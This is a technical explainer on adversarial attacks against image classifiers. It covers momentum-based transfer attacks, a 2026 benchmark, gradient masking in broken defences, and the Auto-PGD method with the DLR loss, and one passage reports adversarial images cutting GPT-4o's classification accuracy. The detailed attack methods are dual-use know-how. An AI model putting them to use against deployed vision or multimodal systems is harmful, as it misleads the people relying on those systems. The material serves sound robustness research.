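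With N = 20, β = 1.5 and ε = 16, the neighbours lie up to 24 brightness steps away in every pixel value, outside the region the final image may occupy. Using images crafted on Inception v3, VMI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 71.7% of the time, 28 percentage points more than MI-FGSM. Against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for MI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, but using the same computation for more MI-FGSM steps would probably not have helped, since even 300 steps barely improve MI-FGSM's transfer.

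*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) introduced EMI-FGSM, which samples points along a line through the image instead of at random around it. The points are evenly spaced on both sides of the image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient, and the attack adds the average of their gradients to the accumulated momentum. In the paper's tests, sampling along the accumulated momentum instead made the attack transfer considerably worse. Sampling at random made it transfer worse to ordinary networks but slightly better to adversarially trained ones.

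### Momentum gathered in advance

MI-FGSM starts with zero momentum, so a few early gradients decide its first steps. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* proposed GI-FGSM, which builds up momentum before the attack begins. It runs a few MI-FGSM steps with an enlarged step size, discards the resulting image, and starts the attack from the original image with the accumulated momentum. The larger steps let it sample gradients from a wider area.

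In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, the rehearsal noticeably affected only a few of the five momentum attacks tested and did not help NI-FGSM. Filling the total with gradients from five random points near the image takes as much computation as five rehearsal steps, but it improved all five attacks, and by a larger margin.

### Flat regions of the loss

An adversarial image at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss can have a low loss on the target if the target's peak is slightly shifted. The same shift lowers the loss very little on a broad plateau, so several attacks since 2022 search for regions where the loss is both high and flat.

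Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) first finds the small extra change that lowers the loss most, then raises the loss at that point. PGN penalises the size of the gradient, since the loss is flatter where the gradient is small. Doing this exactly requires second derivatives, which PGN approximates by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Like RAP, MEF looks for nearby points where the loss is low, but it chooses its samples using gradients it has already computed, which saves some computation.

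### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers who introduce an attack choose their own surrogates, targets and competing attacks, so success rates are hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into six classes and evaluated each class under common settings. For the untargeted gradient-based attacks, they used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images resized to 224 × 224 pixels, ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The twelve targets other than the surrogate were three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. As before, the averages below exclude the surrogate, which the published averages include.

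| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network | Average over 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5% | 15.4% | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 72.6% | 18.9% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 49.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 84.7% | 25.2% | 43.6% | 50.9% |
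| PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 75.7% |

MI-FGSM is now weak when used alone. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks, 20 have a higher published average, one ties with it, and five have a lower one, including FGSM and I-FGSM. But it is still the default base for most of the attacks that transform the image, change the loss, modify the surrogate or use a model ensemble. The best untargeted attack in the benchmark, OPS, applies transformations and random perturbations while computing gradients, and averages 90.4% over the same twelve targets.

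The comparison holds the number of steps constant, but not the amount of computation. Ten steps of MI-FGSM require 10 gradient computations, while ten steps of VMI-FGSM with its usual 20 neighbours require 210. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the amount of computation. They also found that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM transfer less well than it does, which they attribute to unfair comparisons. Because these details can change the results, they further recommend saving images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing them, and using the newer published weights for ResNet models, which are more robust than the old ones.

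### Replacing the sign

All the attacks in the table use only a sign to move each pixel. I-FGSM takes the sign from the latest gradient, and the momentum attacks take it from the running total. A pixel whose gradient or running total is 0.9 therefore moves as far as one whose value is 0.0001. Using only the sign can also keep an attack from settling. If the loss is highest at a pixel value of 100.3 and I-FGSM starts at 100 with steps of 1, it alternates between 101 and 100 without getting closer.

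Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from the fact that the sign of a number is the number divided by the square root of its own square. A signed step is therefore an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, set by the latest value alone. Their attack, AdaMI, sets it from a running average instead. It updates the total g much as MI-FGSM does, then computes for each pixel value i

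$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,g_{t+1,i}^{2},\qquad x_{t+1} = P_S\left(x_t + \alpha_t\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}+\delta}}\right)$$

The division is entry by entry, and the small constant δ prevents division by zero. The "adaptive matrix" of the title is the diagonal matrix that holds the values v. When β = 0, the update reduces to the sign of the total, as in MI-FGSM. With β = 0.5, suppose v is 16 for a pixel and the pixel's total then drops to 0.4. MI-FGSM would still move the pixel a full step, whereas AdaMI moves it about 0.14 of a step.

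The paper proves that AdaMI converges when the step size shrinks as α/√t and the loss is concave over the allowed region. The gap between the highest possible loss and the loss at the average of all the images visited is then at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|g_{1:T,i}\|,$$

where g₁:T,ᵢ lists the totals for pixel value i over the T steps. This falls roughly as 1/√T. Tao and colleagues defend the concavity assumption on the grounds that the region is small and the loss rises within it. But a loss can rise without being concave, and a concave loss has no poor local maxima, which are what momentum was supposed to escape. The theorem also covers the average image, while the attack returns the last one, and it concerns only the surrogate's loss.

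In their tests, with a ResNet-34 surrogate and ε = 8/255, the adaptive matrix raised the average success on seven other networks for every attack, but not by much:

| Attack | With the sign | With the adaptive matrix |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| PGN | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| NCS (flatness-seeking) | 52.3% | 54.3% |

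Some of this may come from tuning, because the experimenters chose β by a grid search and left the rival attacks at their standard settings. AdaMI's images also differed more from the originals than MI-FGSM's did, scoring 34.6 compared with 30.3 on a statistical measure of image difference. AdaMI took slightly longer to run than MI-FGSM (23.8 seconds compared with 20.9), while NCS took 288 seconds.

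Tao and colleagues concede that the improvement is sometimes marginal and explain that AdaMI is built to raise the loss efficiently on the model it attacks. Their white-box tests on models that answer questions about images are consistent with this explanation. MI-FGSM cut PrismVLM's accuracy from 56.9% to 26.0%, and AdaMI cut it to 21.5%.

Earlier replacements for the sign give similar results in the 2026 benchmark, which does not include AdaMI. AI-FGTM, which uses a smooth function and the training algorithm Adam, has a published average of 36.3%, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%. AdaMSI-FGM, which uses adaptive steps and momentum, reaches 39.9%. The sign is a flaw in terms of optimisation theory, but it does not seem to be what limits transfer.

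### Which explanations hold up

The cleanest test of the competing explanations is an ablation in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). It compares three attacks that average gradients from sampled points before each momentum step and differ only in how they choose the points. Using adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, MI-FGSM without sampling had an average success rate of 28.6% against eight other networks. Sampling points at random raised this to 63.7%. Choosing points along the sum of the gradients sampled so far gave 58.8%, and choosing them along only the most recent sampled gradient gave 79.9%.

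Averaging over a neighbourhood therefore accounts for a large part of the gain, which supports the idea behind VMI-FGSM that a single gradient is too noisy to rely on. The direction of sampling also matters. Contrary to the usual account of momentum, following the accumulated direction made successive gradients more alike but worsened transfer, as it had in the EMI-FGSM paper four years earlier. Niu and colleagues think the early, unreliable samples influence all the later ones. The result is evidence against the view that a steadier direction is always better, but not against momentum itself, because all three attacks still used momentum between steps.

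The evidence on flatness is harder to interpret. PGN and MEF, the two best gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark, both seek flat regions. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) also found, in theory and in tests, that flatness improves transfer as long as the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. But PGN also averages over random neighbours, and most of its lead seems to come from this sampling. GNP, another attack in the benchmark, penalises the gradient's size and reaches only 38.9% over the twelve targets, compared with PGN's 68.2%. GRA, which averages nearby gradients and has no explicit penalty, reaches 65.4%.

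The two explanations also overlap mathematically. The average gradient over a neighbourhood is the gradient of the average loss there, so an attack that follows it favours flat regions of high loss, even without an explicit flatness term in its objective.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that earlier attacks measured flatness badly. RAP measures how far the loss can drop within a small radius, and PGN measures the size of the gradient. Either can settle on a small flat region with steep drops around it. Their attack, AFA, combines both measures. Its adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 95.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% for PGN. AFA computes four gradients for each of 20 samples at every step, for a total of 800 over the whole attack.

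The new measure probably does not explain the attack's success. Zhang and colleagues found that the objective worked much better once they added the plain gradients at three neighbouring points. In the settings they report, the flatness terms have a weight of about 0.003 and each of the four plain gradients has a weight of about 1, so the update is almost exactly another average of nearby gradients.

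Flatness is not enough for good transfer either. Niu and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial images and found that PGN reached flat regions at the expense of a higher loss. Their attack found flat regions with higher loss and transferred better, at 79.9% compared with 73.8% for PGN.

Faster convergence is the least supported explanation for better transfer. Wang and colleagues list it among the factors associated with better transfer, but AdaMI consistently raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM and improved transfer by only two points.

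### Why a failed transfer attack proves little

A transfer success rate depends on the surrogate and the attack as much as on the target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that GI-FGSM fooled ResNet-101 on 99.0% of images and an undefended vision transformer on 17.2%. Niu and colleagues found that MI-FGSM fooled a vision transformer on every image when it could use that network's own gradients.

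Changing the surrogate can reverse the ranking of two targets. In the same experiments by Niu and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception-ResNet v2 on 56.1% of images and the transformer PiT on 17.3%, which makes PiT look far more robust. With a transformer as the surrogate, the rates were 39.4% and 50.1%, which makes PiT look less robust.

A better attack can also change whether a defence appears robust, even with the same surrogate. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. With DiffPure in place, MI-FGSM examples caused errors on 13.3% of images and OPS examples on 88.9%, although both attacks used the same ResNet-50 surrogate and the same ε.

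The same thing happened with commercial models. Niu and colleagues computed adversarial images on three surrogate models together and asked five multimodal models, which take both images and text, to classify them. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly classified 77.1% of the unaltered images and 77.0% of the MI-FGSM images. That result alone would suggest almost perfect robustness, but GPT-4o's accuracy was 43.1% on images made with Niu and colleagues' own attack.

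The benchmark's results can also mislead because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including those the network gets wrong without any attack. Such images probably account for much of the roughly 40% that the adversarially trained network misclassified under each of I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate, raised the figure to 70.8%.

An attack's strength on one model also does not carry over to others. Tao and colleagues used AutoAttack to generate adversarial images on ResNet-34, then tested them on other models. The images fooled ResNet-34 99.6% of the time but a small vision transformer only 8.7% of the time, half of MI-FGSM's 17.4%. A transferred attack that succeeds still lowers the upper bound on the target's robust accuracy, but a failed one leaves the bound unchanged because the attacker may have chosen the wrong surrogate.

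## Why fixed-step attacks overstated robustness, and the Auto-PGD remedy (2018–2020)

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, so researchers usually test a model by attacking it with its own gradients. In 2018 it became clear that these white-box tests were often unreliable too. Many defences had withstood PGD or similar attacks in their designers' tests, then lost most of their robust accuracy when other researchers attacked them more carefully.

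### Broken defences and the 2019 guidelines

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", a kind of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model each paper had set.

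Athalye and colleagues found three ways a design can spoil the gradient. The first is to include an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.61. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so the derivative is zero. To attack such a defence, they run the image through the real encoding but compute the gradient using a smooth approximation of it, a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

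Other defences add randomness, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may then be of little use for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Still other defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid the chain by searching over a different variable, or approximate it with BPDA.

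| Defence | Source of the bad gradient | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Discrete codes | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Discrete codes | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | Discrete and random operations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0.0% |
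| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image with a generative model | Long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |

The partial break was of Defense-GAN, which also uses a generative model to clean the image. The attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits.

The two papers that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Adding thermometer encoding to the same kind of training lowered this to 30%. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

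The original results contained warnings. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut the adversarially trained thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, a larger ε does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images.

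Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist in 2019. Above all, they call for an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, because existing attacks with default settings have only been tuned against existing defences. They also advise evaluators to try at least one attack that uses no gradients, and to count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. For iterative attacks, they recommend doubling the number of iterations to check convergence, trying different step sizes, and starting from several random points (earlier work had found at least ten to be effective).

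In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mindlessly. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences do not pass them all. Croce and Hein later found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without new tuning for each defence. To build one, they had to correct two faults in PGD: its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

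### One step size does not suit every model

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already shown how much PGD's settings could matter. One defence they attacked was logit squeezing, which discourages large logits during training. They attacked it on 1,000 MNIST digits, with an ℓ∞ limit of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale.

| PGD settings | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
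|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55, one start (the default) | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of 50, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing produced a loss surface with many local maxima, where PGD got stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. On CIFAR-10, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 27.0% with the default attack settings to 1.7% with stronger ones. Mosbach and colleagues recommended a grid search over PGD's settings and many restarts.

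The rows above change the step size and the number of steps together, while Croce and Hein's results change only the step size. The table below gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defences under plain PGD with the cross-entropy loss, always with 100 iterations and five restarts.

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper version of the standard method | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
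| Feature scattering, which uses a different kind of training attack | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Restricting the hidden space, which separates the classes inside the network | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

The best step size for attacking the first defence is the worst for the other two. A tester who chose ε/10 because it worked on the first would overstate the second's robustness by ten percentage points. Results on defences like these contradict Athalye and colleagues' earlier claim that the choice of optimiser matters far less than using an iterative attack, though the claim may hold for ordinary networks.

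A fixed step size is hard to choose. Large signed steps jump back and forth across a maximum without settling on it. Small steps can settle, but with a step of ε/100, a pixel needs 100 steps in the same direction to get from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, so the attack is likely to stop at whatever maximum is nearby.

PGD also doesn't adapt to the number of iterations, so its tenth step is the same whether the run will last 25 iterations or 1,000. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, which did not give better final results. This weakens the guidelines' test of doubling the iterations. An attack with a poor step size can pass the test because its loss has stopped rising, even though a different step size would cause many more images to be misclassified.

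Carlini and colleagues advised trying several step sizes. They also noted that most settings can be changed in one direction without weakening the attack, for example by adding iterations or restarts. Either raising or lowering the step size can weaken the attack, so a tester has to search for a good value on every new model.

### How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations, N.

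The attack starts from the original image or a random point in the allowed region S, with a step size of η = 2ε. An ℓ∞ region is 2ε wide, so a step of this size can take a pixel value from one edge to the other. At each iteration, APGD first takes an ordinary PGD step of size η from the current image, using the gradient's sign for ℓ∞ and the rescaled gradient for ℓ2. This gives a trial point u. APGD then mixes the move to this point with the previous move and projects the result back onto S:

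$$x_{t+1} = P_S\big(x_t + \alpha\,(u_{t+1}-x_t) + (1-\alpha)(x_t-x_{t-1})\big),\qquad \alpha = 0.75$$

Three quarters of the new move come from the gradient and one quarter from the previous displacement. The first step has no previous displacement, so it is a plain PGD step.

In a one-pixel example, the pixel value starts at 100, ε = 8, and the loss is highest at 101. The allowed range is 92 to 108, and the first step size is 16. The gradient points upwards, so the pixel moves to 108. There the gradient points downwards, and the trial point is 92. Plain PGD would move to 92, but APGD moves to 108 − 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 8 = 98. Its next two positions are 103 and 96. Plain PGD with this step size would keep jumping between 108 and 92. APGD makes smaller jumps but still cannot settle near 101 until its step size shrinks.

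APGD reviews its step size only at certain iterations, called checkpoints. At checkpoint w_j, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss:

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j-1} \mathbf{1}\big[J(x_{i+1},y) > J(x_i,y)\big] < 0.75\,(w_j-w_{j-1})$$

The second condition is that the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then. This catches cycles, such as a loss that repeatedly goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, then drops back to 1.0. Three of every four updates raise the loss, which is enough not to trigger the first condition, but the attack makes no progress.

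Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best image. In the one-pixel example, only two of the first four moves raise the loss. If this continued, APGD would halve the step size at the first checkpoint and restart from 100, the closest it had come to 101.

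The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the budget, w_j = ⌈p_j N⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The fractions start with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22. If d_j is the gap between p_{j−1} and p_j, the later fractions follow from

$$d_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\; d_j-0.03),\qquad p_{j+1} = p_j+d_{j+1}$$

Each interval is therefore 3% of the budget shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the second checkpoint comes at 22 + 19 = 41, the third at 41 + 16 = 57, and so on:

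| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Updates that must raise the loss to avoid the first condition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 |

In Croce and Hein's pseudocode, the check at iteration 99 comes after the final update, so at most seven halvings can affect the search. At ε = 8/255, seven halvings would reduce the step size from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level.

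With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so a larger budget gives APGD a longer exploration phase. Croce and Hein ran APGD on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations, and compared it to PGD with momentum at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget, and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

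Croce and Hein call APGD parameter-free, but it contains constants, such as 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. They chose these once and kept them for every model, dataset and norm. This takes the choice away from the tester, who might otherwise stop tuning the attack as soon as a defence looked good. The constants may not suit every defence, however.

### Momentum for transfer and momentum for search

APGD and MI-FGSM both use momentum, but MI-FGSM takes the sign of its running total of gradients, whereas APGD takes the sign of the latest gradient and then combines the resulting step with the previous one. APGD's step therefore depends on the sign of each pixel's gradient but not on its size.

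The two attacks also remember for different lengths of time. If projection does not interfere, APGD's move is

$$x_{t+1}-x_t = 0.75\,s_t + 0.1875\,s_{t-1} + 0.047\,s_{t-2} + \dots,$$

where s_t is the plain PGD step at iteration t. A step from three iterations ago has 1/64 of the weight of the latest one. MI-FGSM, at its usual μ = 1, does not discount old gradients at all.

These choices suit each attack's purpose. MI-FGSM uses a direction that several gradients share because other networks may share it too, whereas APGD only needs to fool the model under test. Croce and Hein include momentum so that each of APGD's very large early steps keeps some bias from the previous one. Momentum seems to matter less here than for transfer. At a step size of ε/4, adding it to PGD changed the robust accuracy of most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by less than 0.1 percentage points. It helped more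 on MNIST where, for example, it lowered one model's robust accuracy from 87.40% to 86.30%.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A well-chosen step size is no use if the computed gradient is zero. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p_y − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other logit z_i is p_i. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

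$$\nabla_x J = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Since the probabilities add up to one, 1 − p_y is the sum of the other probabilities, and the gradient can also take the form

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term of the gradient is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, weighted by the probability of that wrong class. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all the weights are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

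In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not hinder an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But networks usually run in single precision, which stores about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 17, its probability p_y rounds to exactly 1. If the gap is more than about 104, the probabilities of the wrong classes also round to exactly zero. The computed gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so the attack does not move.

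Suppose a network gives three classes the logits (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change the prediction for any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. The cross-entropy gradient, however, changes completely:

| Logits | Derivatives of the loss, exact | Derivatives in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) | (−0.133, 0.117, 0.016) |
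| (50, 30, 10) | (−2×10⁻⁹, 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻¹⁸) | (0, 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻¹⁸) |
| (500, 300, 100) | (−10⁻⁸⁷, 10⁻⁸⁷, 2×10⁻¹⁷⁴) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the middle row, rounding has removed the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's score and left the part that raises the other classes' scores. The attack still moves, but in a distorted direction. In the last row, rounding has removed the whole gradient.

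This had happened in practice years earlier. Defensive distillation trained a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then used it without the division, which made the inputs to softmax T times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) traced a failed attack to this scaling. Dividing the logits by T again restored the gradients, and the distilled network proved no more secure than an ordinary one.

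Croce and Hein ran the same kind of test on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had trained in 2019 by controlling the position of its decision boundaries. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits greatly lowered the measured robust accuracy without changing the classifier's decisions.

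Choosing better steps could not solve this problem. On the full test set, the model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Six versions of PGD, as well as APGD, each reduced this accuracy to 78.94% when using cross-entropy.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of rescaling the logits on the same model. They ran 100 PGD steps with momentum and a shrinking step size, and changed only the loss. The model's accuracy was 79.12% under attack with ordinary cross-entropy, but 40.15% when they rescaled the logits at every step so that the highest exceeded the second highest by exactly one.

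Rescaling also lowered the accuracy of the 14 other CIFAR-10 models in their ℓ∞ comparison, by 0.45 to 3.18 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to rounding and underflow, the loss of numbers too small to represent, but another cause may contribute on these models. If the correct class's logit leads by only 0.5, rescaling doubles the logits, and the softmax then puts more of its weight on the closest wrong class. The attack would concentrate on that class even in exact arithmetic. Repeating the comparison in double precision would show how much of the drop comes from numerical errors.

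### The difference of logits ratio

An obvious way to avoid the softmax is to use the logits directly. The CW loss, named after Carlini and the security researcher David Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it uses no probabilities that can round to zero. But it still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits (5, 3, 1) by 100 changes the loss from −2 to −200. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask this loss's gradients too.

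Their own loss divides CW by another difference of logits, so that the scale cancels. Write z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ for the logits in descending order. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{CW}(x,y)}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss is −2/(5 − 1) = −0.5 for the logits (5, 3, 1) and −200/(500 − 100) = −0.5 for (500, 300, 100). Adding the same number to every logit does not change it either. The original network and the rescaled one therefore have the same DLR loss and gradient at every image.

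While the classifier is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Because of the denominator, it is closer to 0 when the top two classes have similar scores and the third is well behind. It reaches 0 when the second class ties with the correct one and becomes positive when the classifier is wrong.

This preference can also lead the attack to lower the third-highest logit, which raises the loss without bringing the image closer to misclassification. If the logits go from (5, 3, 1) to (5, 3, −3), DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.25, although the correct class is still ahead by 2.

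In a targeted attack, the class t that the attacker wants takes the place of the highest wrong class, and the denominator changes as well:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_{t}(x,y) = \frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Without the second change, the loss could become constant. Suppose the logits are (5, 3, 1, −1), the first class is correct and the third is the target. With the old denominator, the loss would be (1 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as the target remained in third place, so its gradient would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss is −4/5 = −0.8, and it changes as the target's logit rises.

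The untargeted DLR loss needs at least three classes, because it uses the third-highest logit. The targeted form needs at least four. Its implementation in Torchattacks, a public library of attack code, averages the third- and fourth-highest logits, so it cannot run on a three-class classifier.

Cross-entropy remains useful alongside DLR. Raising the cross-entropy loss lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which Croce and Hein found helpful against randomised defences, where an image that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next run. Cross-entropy can also be the stronger loss against models without randomisation. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, APGD reduced accuracy to 44.56% with cross-entropy and to 46.03% with DLR.

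### APGD and PGD on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 published models with ℓ∞ defences, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 did best most often, so the averages below use it. The last column is a harder test for APGD, because it compares APGD on each model with whichever of the six versions did best there.

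| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Models on which APGD did at least as well as all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The 32 models for cross-entropy include two ties, both on models by Atzmon and colleagues.

APGD's gains are small on average and vary widely between models. With the DLR loss, eight models account for more than three quarters of its total gain over PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. On one of them, APGD lowered robust accuracy from 53.27% to 40.33%, while on the network of Mądry and colleagues the drop was only from 46.30% to 46.03%. APGD's main advantage is therefore that it avoids large errors on unusual defences without tuning. On an ordinary adversarially trained model, a sensible fixed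 step gives nearly the same robust accuracy.

The choice of loss mattered more on average than the choice of step size. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by about 5.5 points, but nearly all of this net change came from seven models. The most extreme was a CIFAR-10 network trained with a loss other than cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 85.58% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% under APGD with DLR.

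CW and DLR perform similarly on average under PGD, but CW fails more badly on some models. Across all the attacks, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. CW did better on Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, where Yu and colleagues found that CW reduced accuracy to 40.07% and DLR to 45.10%.

With cross-entropy, APGD lost to the best version of PGD on 11 models. On five of these the difference was less than 0.1 points. Five of the other six were CIFAR-10 defences on which the best attack was plain PGD with the very large step of 2ε:

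| Defence | Cross-entropy: PGD, step 2ε | Cross-entropy: APGD | DLR: PGD, step 2ε | DLR: APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 57.31% | 62.03% | 46.57% | 48.96% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 62.52% | 69.36% | 46.72% | 49.40% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 51.29% | 54.80% | 48.09% | 48.41% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 54.96% | 57.19% | 38.23% | 40.33% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 61.03% | 67.77% | 35.15% | 36.58% |

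Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient carefully does not help. PGD with a step of 2ε behaves more like a guided random search. Every step moves each pixel with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its allowed range, so PGD can test up to 100 different corners of the region in 100 iterations. APGD starts with the same step size, but its momentum keeps many moves short of the edge, and it halves the step as soon as too few updates raise the loss. It probably stops exploring too early on these models. The 2ε step is still a poor general choice, because it did clearly worse than smaller steps on most of the other models.

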